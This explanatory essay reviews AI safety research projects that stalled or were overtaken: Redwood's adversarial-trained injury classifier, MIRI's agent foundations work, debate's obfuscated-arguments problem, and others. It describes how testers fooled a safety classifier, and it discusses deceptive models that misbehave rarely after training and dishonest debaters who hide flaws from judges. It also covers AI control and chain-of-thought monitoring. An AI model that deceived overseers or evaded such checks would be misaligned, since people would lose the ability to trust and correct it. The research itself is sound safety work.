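Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the project, and work began in August 2021. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's adversarial training team, explained the reasoning to Filan in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Part of the alignment problem is that people may be unable to tell whether an AI system's actions are good. But even if they could judge any action they examined, examining every action of a deployed system might cost too much, and a single bad one could be catastrophic. Redwood wanted to study the danger of rare failures separately, so it chose a failure that people can easily recognise.

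The researchers were thinking of a deceptive model that behaves well in training and causes harm later. Such a model could misbehave only in situations that never come up in training, or at random but so rarely that testers would probably miss it. The filter therefore had to avoid failures both when people searched for them and on large random samples.

Redwood used *adversarial training*, in which people search for inputs that a model gets wrong and developers then train the model on them. The team believed that success would be the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding, with extremely high reliability, a kind of failure that is hard to define formally. It expected to need new techniques, which might later help with more powerful systems.

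### The experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a system with two parts. A generator trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and produced a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another.

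The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. It then added adversarial examples in three rounds, each time removing the same number of ordinary snippets:

- Contractors wrote snippets that described injuries but got low scores from the classifier. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 reworded these snippets, which gave another 12,514.
- Contractors used a new tool to rewrite snippets that described injuries, which gave 4,904 more. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

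The system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This strict threshold discarded over half of the generator's proposals but barely affected the quality of the stories. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
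|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The contractors took about twice as long to find a failure after training, whether or not they used the tool. But the aim was a filter that never failed, so a doubling was a small step. Starting from 13 minutes, the time would have to double about 13 times before finding one failure took a working year. One reader of Redwood's announcement suspected that the first doubling was also much easier to achieve than later ones would be.

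The random sample could hardly have shown an improvement, because a classifier that misses two injuries on average would still miss none, the best possible result, about 14% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to the strict threshold, which worked just as well with the classifier without adversarial training.

### What the team found afterwards

The team published a less favourable account in September 2022, after further experiments. They acknowledged that adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and found that their classifiers had not fitted the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples that people had written. With a cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, the classifier labelled as harmless more than 99% of the held-out rewrites made with the tool, although most of them described injuries.

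The threshold was so low that this can be true even though the final classifier caught most of the examples that earlier versions had missed. Training could raise an example's score from 0.1% to 1%, enough for the filter to reject it, while the classifier still rated it almost certainly harmless.

A member of the team also used the tool to look for a gross failure, and found one in about 40 minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* quotes the example. After a romantic conversation about a garden, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, having shouted about patrol vehicles and personal watercraft. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, so the filter would have accepted it. Other examples in the article also open gently, describe extreme violence in a few words and then switch to text from an unrelated genre.

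### Neither a success nor a negative result

The team said it had not demonstrated a negative result either, because poor choices in training could explain the outcome. Researchers can say this after almost any failure, but Redwood had specific evidence for it. Its classifier hadn't learned from its adversarial examples, so the experiment was a poor test of what happens when a classifier does.

The failure is stronger evidence against some claims than others. If someone gives a 50% chance that adversarial training can ever produce extreme reliability, but thinks an attempt with these flaws had only a 10% chance of succeeding even with a sound method, the failure lowers their estimate only to 47%. If they instead give a 50% chance that the method is easy, so that even a flawed first attempt would work 80% of the time, their estimate falls to 17%. These percentages are illustrative, but the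 team drew a similar distinction. It concluded that researchers shouldn't expect robustness in difficult settings while making many mistakes, and that its results were little evidence about easier settings and better execution.

Later work gives this interpretation some support. Anthropic used a related approach in its *constitutional classifiers*, trained to block jailbreaks. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Redwood researchers Shlegeris and Greenblatt look back on the project. Greenblatt's impression is that Anthropic's classifiers worked well without tools as elaborate as Redwood's, and he thinks Redwood could perhaps have built something like them in 2022 or 2023. But Anthropic was not trying to eliminate every failure, so its success doesn't show that Redwood's original goal was achievable.

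It also does not show that Redwood's project led to Anthropic's. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who said that Redwood's paper had not influenced the work much.

An ambiguous failure leaves the next decision almost as uncertain as before, despite the work that went into the project. About six people worked on this one at first, and the number grew over the first six months, so Redwood put in at least three person-years during that period. It learned a lot about running such a project, but little about whether adversarial training could meet the project's original goal.

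### The team's diagnosis

One problem was that Redwood had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical example, a character's remark implies that someone slit another person's throat the day before. The training data contained few blatant failures, so the team was not surprised that some remained. It thought rewarding contractors for the most obvious injuries would have worked better.

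The team also updated the model only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The team suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of these attacks, which would explain much of the measured improvement even if the classifier had become no better at recognising injuries. If the team had retrained it more often, on smaller batches of attacks, the old tricks would have stopped working and contractors would have had to find new ones.

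The task was a more basic problem. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. In the next sentence, the timer runs out. A classifier that approves this may not understand that she was injured. A larger model would probably do better, but researchers would learn little from that about how to stop a capable system from doing harm on purpose. The team wanted future tasks in which only a competent model could fail badly.

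Ziegler also told Filan that the definition of an injury had been too broad. He would have preferred to test the classifier on a narrow set of clear injuries and train it to avoid a wider set, leaving a margin for error.

Ziegler also described a smaller mistake. The team had chosen its fan fiction alphabetically by file name, so the generator learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, and the random sample may have covered a narrow range of injuries. The researchers did not fix this because all their data so far came from that generator. The work spent on the old labels was a sunk cost, but replacing them would have taken more work. Ziegler was unsure whether the team had made the right choice.

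### Starting again and correcting the record

The team had a list of repairs to the original system but did not make them. Changing the task and training the generator itself would have meant starting almost from scratch anyway, and relying on contractors made every experiment slow. Simple tasks that a computer could check would let the team learn faster which attacks and training methods worked. One task Ziegler suggested to Astral Codex Ten was deciding whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one.

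This was a pivot within the same research programme. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood on the simpler tasks, said the team stopped after several months of disappointing progress. He thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two months, and that some of the delay came from not knowing the existing research.

The team had meanwhile changed how it described the original project. The first announcement had described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive AI. It reported the doubling in attack time, but not the later evidence that the classifier had failed to fit its examples. In September, the team said the tone had been too positive, expressed regret for giving a misleading impression, and added a notice to the original post.

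Shlegeris, who was not closely involved in the announcement, thinks Redwood felt pressure to look strong and competent. It was competing with Anthropic for staff and wanted to become the natural place for safety researchers to work. Several people objected to the announcement. For Shlegeris, the most helpful criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder.

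The over-optimism also affected decisions inside Redwood. In late 2021, before the paper came out, Redwood's leaders decided that the project had gone well, a judgement Shlegeris now considers premature. They split the organisation's research between adversarial training and interpretability. They became more pessimistic about interpretability too, particularly around December 2022, when the results of their own tests of published explanations were unimpressive. After looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give an advantage, they moved to *AI control*, which looks for ways to prevent or detect harm even if a model is working against its developers. Their first control project took two or three people about four months.

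### Too ambitious, or too slow to learn?

In 2023, outside critics called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples. On one standard benchmark, the best systems still classified fewer than half of the images correctly after attackers made barely visible changes to them. Redwood's contractors could change the text however they liked, which made defence even harder. The critics thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading more of this research and talking to specialists.

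Steinhardt replied that almost any ambitious project looks doomed in hindsight. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected failure. He thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem but taken too long to discover that its approaches were unlikely to work. The critics answered that they did not object to the problem either, but had wanted the team to bring a new idea to it.

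Steinhardt still disagreed, though he saw a mistake in how Redwood had set up the task. The task combined two ambitious goals, resisting unrestricted attacks and handling a type of failure that only people could judge. Redwood cared mainly about resisting attacks, so he thought it should have started with the simplest task that allowed unrestricted attacks. As an adviser, he was not a neutral judge of Redwood, but his criticism fits the team's own decision to move to simpler tasks.

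The record of failed defences is a good reason to think success unlikely, but an unlikely idea can still be worth a small test. Redwood's first test was not small, and Shlegeris now thinks the organisation should have assumed that its first machine learning paper would go badly and begun with a one-month project that produced something tangible. Greenblatt worries that Redwood may since have overcorrected and become too reluctant to pursue ambitious research.

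### Which criterion could have exposed the problem earlier?

Any answer to this question is an inference made with hindsight. In September 2021, about seven weeks into the project, the team was already publishing its classifier's worst mistakes, including its approval of a sentence in which a narrator drops a baby while running. The team planned to offer a public bounty for failures once it no longer knew of any unsafe outputs, so it had described what success would look like. But its published plan included no result or date that would trigger a review.

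The quickest useful criterion would probably have been to require the classifier, after each round of adversarial training, to recognise at least 90% of the injuries in the examples it had just trained on, at a 50% cut-off. This check would have taken little time and needed no new labels. If the classifier failed, the team would have had reason to try a larger model or different training settings before paying for thousands more examples. The classifier might have passed on the first batch, since the published figure comes from the later rewrites made with the tool.

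A second criterion could have tested the goal more directly. At the end of 2021, a researcher who had not worked on the classifier could have spent a day with the best available tools, looking for an obvious injury that the classifier missed. Finding one would have triggered a review. The later search took 40 minutes, so an earlier one would probably have succeeded. It would also have drawn attention to the difference between the borderline cases that contractors were writing and the blatant failures that the classifier was supposed to prevent.

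Neither result would have been a good reason to abandon adversarial training, because both would have revealed problems the team could fix. But a blatant failure found at the end of 2021 would have made it harder for Redwood's leaders to conclude that the project had gone well.

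## Two theoretical programmes, one stopped and one resumed

Redwood could have learned a lot about its filter from a day's search for blatant failures. Theoretical research rarely allows such a quick test, because it aims at a concept or a proof, and there may be nothing to measure until the work is finished. Two theoretical programmes ran into trouble in 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gave up its main line of research because it was going too slowly. Researchers working on *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, got stuck on one problem, and theorists later returned to it.

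### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI's first research agenda, published in 2014, concerned *agent foundations*, the mathematics of how a system can reason and pursue goals when it is part of the world it reasons about. One result, logical induction, was a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. According to *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the researchers' combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by 2035. The institute began some exploratory lines of research, kept them private, and planned to review them that autumn.

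According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), the new work sought a basis for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Developers make today's AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and they don't choose how the resulting network works inside. MIRI also wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test its intuitions and experiment on specific alignment problems.

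MIRI called its aim *deconfusion*, which means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In 1700, for example, even the best mathematicians were confused about infinity in ways that a student can now avoid. Deconfusion is a sensible aim for a young science, but it is hard to know how much confusion is left. MIRI acknowledged that, for the moment, people had to judge its results mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Even so, it wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

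MIRI already had some evidence that theoretical progress is hard to predict. The 2017 strategy compares MIRI's forecasts for 2015 and 2016 with the progress it thought it had made in five of its public research areas, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the ten forecasts were exactly right, but four were wrong by at least two points. MIRI had expected modest progress on one problem in both years and made almost none, while its 2016 work on another problem went well despite looking unpromising beforehand.

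### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

By the end of 2019 MIRI was spending about $6 million a year, and its research team was about to reach 20 people. In the fundraising appeal MIRI (2019), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that progress had been slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He said he felt less confused each week. For example, the researchers had realised that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results yet, but expected them "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

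A year later, in an update (MIRI, 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the domain was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. MIRI stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Lack of money was not the reason, since MIRI had received more than $6 million that year and chose not to hold its usual winter fundraiser.

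The two reports are compatible, because someone can become less confused every week and still be decades from a usable theory. Slow research can therefore pass the more lenient tests without being close to its goal. For example, Nanda considers exploration to be going well if the researcher keeps learning, and MIRI's researchers would have passed that test throughout 2019. Learning is a reason to continue only if it is fast enough to reach the goal, so a long programme also needs an estimate of how far away the goal is.

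### The staff and the other lines of research

Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others moved to new experiments. Work on agent foundations continued in the meantime. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published *Cartesian frames*, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider.

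MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and supporting both kinds of research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it made policy and communication its main priorities. Its leaders had grown less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the public and policymakers had responded to their warnings better than expected.

The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes", according to MIRI (2024). The leadership considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group before deciding to part ways. Abram Demski, a member of the team, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that engaging with the decision process, and later looking for jobs and grants, took up much of his research time in the first half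 of the year.

By late 2025, MIRI's governance strategy was mainly to work out how to halt the development of superintelligence and to discuss this with policymakers (MIRI, 2025). The institute was still concerned about advanced AI but had changed almost everything about how it acted on that concern.

### Testing the deadline argument

Soares argued that alignment researchers are working under a deadline, so if a project is slow enough, they should give it up for one with a real chance of succeeding in time. This argument is useful because it can apply even when nobody knows why the project is slow. Researchers would normally fix poor execution but replace a false theory. If even the fixes would take too long, they should stop in either case.

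The argument still requires an estimate of the time that the remaining work would take, and a similar estimate for the alternative. Suppose that there is an even chance of AGI arriving within ten years, and that the risk is the same every year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is then

0.5^(t/10)

If a theory has a 30% chance of being sound and its remaining 20 years of work have a 25% chance of being finished before AGI, its chance of succeeding in time is 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5%. A team that stops, spends two years searching for a new plan and needs five more to carry it out has a 62% chance of finishing before AGI. Stopping is therefore better if the search has more than about a 12% chance of finding a plan that works. If the old theory needed only ten more years, that threshold would rise to about 24%.

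MIRI had no new plan in 2020 and was pessimistic about most of the proposals it had seen from other researchers, so it was giving up a weak option for the chance of finding a better one. The search did not produce another technical programme that its leaders wanted to put first. The decision may still have been right, since the old work might have produced nothing either, and stopping left Soares and Yudkowsky free to do other things. But the case for stopping depended on a guess about what they would find, as well as on the old work being "too slow".

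A new foundation for AI would also have been of little use until developers built their systems on it, and MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on efficiency or ease of deployment. The time needed for adoption is a reason to stop earlier, as in the stopping formula with a prize that loses value each month. Systems based on gradient descent have since become far more capable, which would have made it harder to persuade developers to switch. This supports MIRI's pessimism about the time available, but it is not evidence that the theory was unsound.

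Other researchers can accept the deadline and still choose differently. In 2026 Garrabrant, Demski and three colleagues formed a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation. The team is continuing MIRI's older research, not the lines that began in 2017. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority in general. The team still sees value in continuing to build the knowledge alignment would need. That is reasonable for a small part of a field, because few others are doing the work and it could matter a great deal if there is more time. It is harder to justify as an organisation's main focus when its leaders expect little time.

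### What outsiders cannot judge

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it explicitly chose to release them. It worried that an insight into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, and writing for outsiders took time that MIRI preferred to spend on research. It also thought that half-formed ideas would be little use to others.

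MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback, more difficulty hiring, and donors who couldn't tell whether the work deserved support. The problem with donors soon appeared. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) mentions donors who felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give.

The secrecy also limits what others can learn from the failure. Outsiders don't know what MIRI built, which experiments it ran or where they went wrong, so they can't tell whether MIRI tested the idea carefully. Someone looking for an alternative to gradient descent today doesn't know whether MIRI ruled out a promising approach or never managed to test it, and might spend years repeating its mistakes.

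MIRI had reason to be cautious, because even a failed approach might contain ideas that speed up AI development. But donors and researchers who have only the team's word cannot check whether a project has made "steady progress" or "largely failed". MIRI could perhaps have described its central assumption and the main things that went wrong without revealing technical details.

### Debate and the obfuscated-arguments problem

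Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In debate, two AI systems give competing answers to a question and criticise each other's answers. A human judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of choosing a destination, where each model proposes one and both then criticise the proposals.

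The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A long argument for a false answer must contain a false step. The honest debater only has to point to that step, and the judge only has to check it. In the idealised 2018 analysis, perfect debaters could therefore help a judge settle questions whose full arguments would be too long for anyone to read.

Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI by having people, in place of AI systems, argue about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that Barnes went through quick cycles of finding and fixing flaws in the rules until one proved too hard to fix. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*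 and had no fix for it.

A small example shows how it arises. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime, and the judge has time to check only one division. The number equals 83 × 97, so it is not prime, but the dishonest debater claims it is. The debater argues that if it were not prime, it would have a factor below 90, but that no number from 2 to 9 divides it, none from 10 to 19 does, and so on up to 80 to 89. Eight of these nine claims are true. The honest debater challenges the ninth, and the judge divides 8,051 by 83 and finds that the claim is false.

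If 8,051 is replaced with the product of two secret 300-digit primes, the honest debater can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that every range is empty. If the honest debater challenges a range, the dishonest one splits it into ten again. After about 300 rounds they would reach a single division, which the judge could check with a computer. But the honest debater has to choose the right range every time and can only guess. A wrong guess leads to a true claim, so the judge sees the objection fail.

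Neither debater knows where the flaw is, and the dishonest one doesn't need to. The judge can't just accept the honest debater's claim that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. In this example the judge could learn to use the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut.

Checking steps at random helps only if the argument has many false steps. If 100 of its 1,000 steps are false, checking 50 will find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only one is false, checking 50 will find it 5% of the time. The problem is therefore worst for arguments in which a single false step ruins the conclusion.

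Barnes and Christiano thought that the problem might also limit *amplification*, a related method that breaks a hard question into easier ones and trains a model to imitate the whole process. The quick cycle of repairing debate's rules stopped. Irving says that the researchers got stuck, which is different from deciding that debate was not worth pursuing. Other work on debate continued around the same time. For example, Evan Hubinger at MIRI spent much of 2020 on it and proposed two alternative versions.

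### Two later protocols

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras returned to the problem with a protocol called *doubly-efficient debate*. The 2018 analysis had allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. The new protocol lets an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more.

The proof assumes that an AI system can work through the whole argument for the correct answer, even if it is much too long for a person, and that people can judge each step. This holds for 8,051, since a computer can try every number below 90 and show the judge that 83 divides it, but not for the 600-digit number. If human judgements are partly random, the proof also requires that small changes in their probabilities have only a limited effect on the answer. The protocol therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by restricting debate to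 questions on which the honest side can work through the whole argument.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which changes what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

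The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. Suppose the prover claims that each of nine ranges is free of factors, but one contains a factor and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each range an 8 in 9 chance of being free of factors, which allows for one false claim without identifying it. To win a challenge reliably, the prover would have to know which ranges have no factors. A prover that did know could exploit the estimator's ignorance, so the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

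One drawback of the protocol is that honest provers need *stable* arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the probabilities. If an argument has nine steps that must all be true, and an estimator gives each an independent 99% chance, the argument's estimated chance of being right is 91%. With 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%, even if every step is in fact true. An honest prover can therefore lose if the only argument it can find for a true claim is long and fragile. Nobody has shown that the questions safety researchers care about usually have stable arguments.

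Some readers doubted that the result was a solution. One admired the formal work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and wanted more experiments on making debate work in practice. A year later, Irving told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that other methods of having models supervise themselves could well run into it too once they go beyond what people can reliably check.

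Experiments with today's models can't settle the matter. Irving says that the models become less accurate after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas a human debate can run to dozens or hundreds of points. A debate that works for three turns may be too short for the problem to appear.

In 2026 Irving co-founded Resolution, which is continuing the theory of debate as one of several bets. Resolution's launch announcement adds that, even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, the method is useless unless practical training leads the models to that strategy. The organisation hopes to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that some training methods become safe with enough data and computing power, but it does not aim to prove this for real neural networks. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a staged commitment, with a base of $108 million and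 a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

### What would justify a return

Barnes and Christiano stated the problem in a form that other researchers could work on. A new protocol had to let an honest debater beat a long argument with a hidden flaw, without needing vastly more computation than the opponent. Anyone could check a proposal against that requirement, and the proofs of 2023 and 2025 show which kinds of argument it can be met for and which remain unsolved. They give anyone who gave up on debate in 2020 a specific reason to reconsider it, and remaining sceptics can say which assumption they reject.

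Stopping a programme for being "too slow" also implies that it could be worth resuming with more time or faster research. Research may become faster. Resolution is betting that AI can speed up theory because computers can check proofs, and Gillen's team hopes to benefit, although Gillen doesn't know how much AI will help. But whether a tenfold speedup would rescue MIRI's 2017 programme depends on how much work was left, and only people who have seen the private research can guess that.

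These are only two cases, and they differ in more than the reason for stopping. Researchers published most of the work on debate, so others could work on the obstacle. Irving also stayed interested in debate from 2018 to 2026, and he might have returned to it even without such a clear problem to solve. Even a well-described obstacle may turn out to be unsolvable.

Not every slow programme has a single obstacle, and inventing one would mislead later researchers. A team in MIRI's position could instead record which step has taken longest, how long it thinks the rest would take, and how much faster the work would have to go to be worth resuming. It could also list the assumptions it never managed to test, so that its successors would know where to begin.

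## Projects overtaken by newer models

MIRI stopped its 2017 research because a usable theory looked too far away. Other projects have much less time, because AI companies release new models every few months and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. A project is *overtaken* when newer models, other people's work or changed circumstances make its result lose its value before the project is finished. This can happen even when the researchers have made no mistakes and their experiments are going well.

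Sometimes a new model does without help what the researchers were trying to make possible. The behaviour they are studying may disappear, leaving nothing to explain or fix. Another group may publish first, in which case the slower team loses fewer citations than most scientists expect but can be left with little to add. The field may also turn to a different question, so that nobody needs the answer to the old one.

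### MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, MIRI offered prizes for a dataset of stories whose writers had recorded their reasoning as they went along. *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* (Nate Soares, posting as So8res, 2021) proposed that language models would be easier to understand if developers trained them to produce "visible thoughts". MIRI wanted to test this by training a model on the stories and the recorded reasoning.

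The stories were text adventures, in which a player types an action and a *dungeon master* describes what happens next. MIRI asked writers to record the dungeon master's thoughts at each step, such as what is happening out of sight or what the player is probably wondering. In the sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. The dungeon master's thoughts note that a fire mage has just found a zombie, and that the student's friend recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. So the friend says he hopes the mage won't set the academy on fire.

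A model trained on these stories would predict a thought from the story so far, then use that thought to predict the next passage. MIRI hoped that an untrained observer could read the thoughts and foresee how the story would develop, and that changing a thought would change the story in a controllable way.

Each story, or run, would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, and would take a skilled author about two months. MIRI guessed that it needed about 100 runs, or 20 years of one author's work, so finishing within a year would have required about 20 skilled authors working full-time from the start. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million to anyone who could produce 100 more.

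MIRI already had evidence that the dataset would be difficult to build. It had tried to do so privately in mid-2021 and found the work too slow, which was one reason for going public. Seven weeks after the announcement, it had accepted one partial run of 266 steps, worth $5,320, while the full dataset needed about 100,000 steps. One early submission is a poor guide to what an organised team could produce, but Soares set no deadline for such a team to form.

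MIRI (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was closing the project. It had hoped to build a new type of dataset and to find someone who could run the work without much supervision from its leaders, but had done neither. Machine learning had also moved on, and MIRI explained that a dataset it could have used in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later.

Four months later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Developers train such *reasoning models* largely by rewarding correct answers to problems they can check, which doesn't require millions of words of annotated fiction. MIRI stopped before these models came out, so they can't be the reason, but they would have removed much of the dataset's purpose even if MIRI had finished it.

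They also changed what safety researchers wanted to know. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe written reasoning as an opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. In an online summary of the paper, they recall that seven years earlier many people in AI safety had expected opaque agents trained by reinforcement learning. With models that already reasoned in readable text, researchers could study how far to trust that text and how to keep it readable. MIRI's original question still matters because, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

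### How quickly a result loses its value

A half-life gives a rough way to include this risk in a plan. If a result would be worth V today and its value halves every h months, then finishing it in t months gives

V × 2^(−t/h)

The Visible Thoughts Project was open for 30 months. With a half-life of 12 months, a result that takes 30 months keeps 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, of its value. The table shows the share that remains under other assumptions:

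| Months to finish | Half-life of 24 months | Half-life of 12 months | Half-life of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 12 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 42% | 18% | 3% |

Faster AI progress shortens the half-life of a project's value, but it may also shorten the project. The value left at the end depends only on the ratio of the two, so if the half-life drops from 12 months to 6, a project that takes 15 months instead of 30 still keeps 18% of its value. The projects most at risk are those that depend on people who don't get any faster, such as skilled authors, volunteers or a client's managers. Progress can also speed up during a project. If the half-life is 12 months for the first year and 6 months after that, a 30-month project keeps only 6% of its value.

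Releasing the work in parts helps. Three equal parts, finished after 10, 20 and 30 months, together keep 35% of their value instead of 18%, provided that each is useful without the others. Ten finished adventures might have been enough for a small experiment in 2022, and MIRI considered testing with fewer or shorter ones.

The calculation can also change a decision partway through a project. Suppose a team starts work on a result that would be worth 100 today, with a half-life of 12 months. The work costs 1 a month and the team expects to finish in 12 months, when the result would be worth 50, so the project is clearly worthwhile. At month 20, the team still needs another 10 months. The result will be worth about 18 by then and finishing will cost 10, so the team should continue unless it has something better to do. If the half-life falls to 6 months at month 20, the finished result will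 be worth slightly less than 10, and the team should stop.

Results rarely lose value this smoothly. A result may keep nearly all its value for a year and lose it on the day a new model comes out. The formula still works as an average, since a 5.6% chance each month of becoming worthless gives a half-life of 12 months. But when losses are sudden, a team learns more by checking after each major release than by waiting for a scheduled review. The two researchers building a lie detector could rerun their one-day comparison with a judge model whenever a better judge comes out.

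The result's half-life is a guess, and a pessimistic guess could justify abandoning almost anything that takes longer than a few months. It is safer to say what would make the result worthless, then estimate how soon that might happen.

### A start-up built on GPT-3's weaknesses

AISafety.com, a small start-up, lost its research question when a better model arrived, as its founder describes in *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023). The company planned to automate office work for businesses with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to get data for alignment research in return.

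Elverlin suspected that GPT-3 made some of its mistakes because language models in general can't reason strategically. If so, researchers might expect such models to become dangerous later than they would otherwise have predicted. In one example, a customer asks whether a product can arrive by a certain date. The company would narrowly miss the date if it followed its normal procedure, but the order would be very profitable, so a human employee would make an exception. The team couldn't get GPT-3 to do so.

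In November 2021, Elverlin gave the start-up a 20% chance of success. Elverlin put in about $55,000 and took no salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, added $50,000. A large company soon paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, but the project didn't produce the data the team wanted. The company's automation department then began a competing project.

By mid-April 2023, after 18 months, Elverlin saw three major obstacles. The main customer was not going to commit, Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office, and experiments with GPT-4 suggested that the mistakes had probably come from GPT-3's limited abilities rather than a deeper difference in strategic reasoning. Elverlin closed the business, citing rapid progress in language models and ordinary start-up difficulties, including unfamiliar technology, trouble finding customers, and a policy of secrecy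 that was meant to avoid advancing AI capabilities but made it harder to raise money.

One reader suggested the team could have tested demand earlier by having a person do the work behind the scenes. Elverlin agreed that this might have worked and that the start-up could then have failed faster. That would have tested only the business. To test the research idea, the team could have compared the larger and smaller versions of GPT-3. If the larger ones made more sensible exceptions, the weakness would probably fade in later models. But if every version failed completely, the team would have had no warning from the comparison.

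### Ought's move from people to language models

Ought, a research nonprofit, began with experiments in which people played the part of future AI systems. It wanted to know whether a group could solve a complex problem if each person saw only a small piece of it, a question that mattered for both debate and amplification.

Ought (2020) used claims about film reviews in the last such experiment it reported. An expert who had read a review supported a claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Participants then judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. A claim passed only if every step seemed valid to them.

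Ought collected 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, each argued at three levels of detail. With the most detailed arguments and the settings that worked best in hindsight, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Under another setting, accuracy was only 55% because participants disagreed so much about individual steps. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form" and listed changes it expected to help, such as longer arguments and different instructions.

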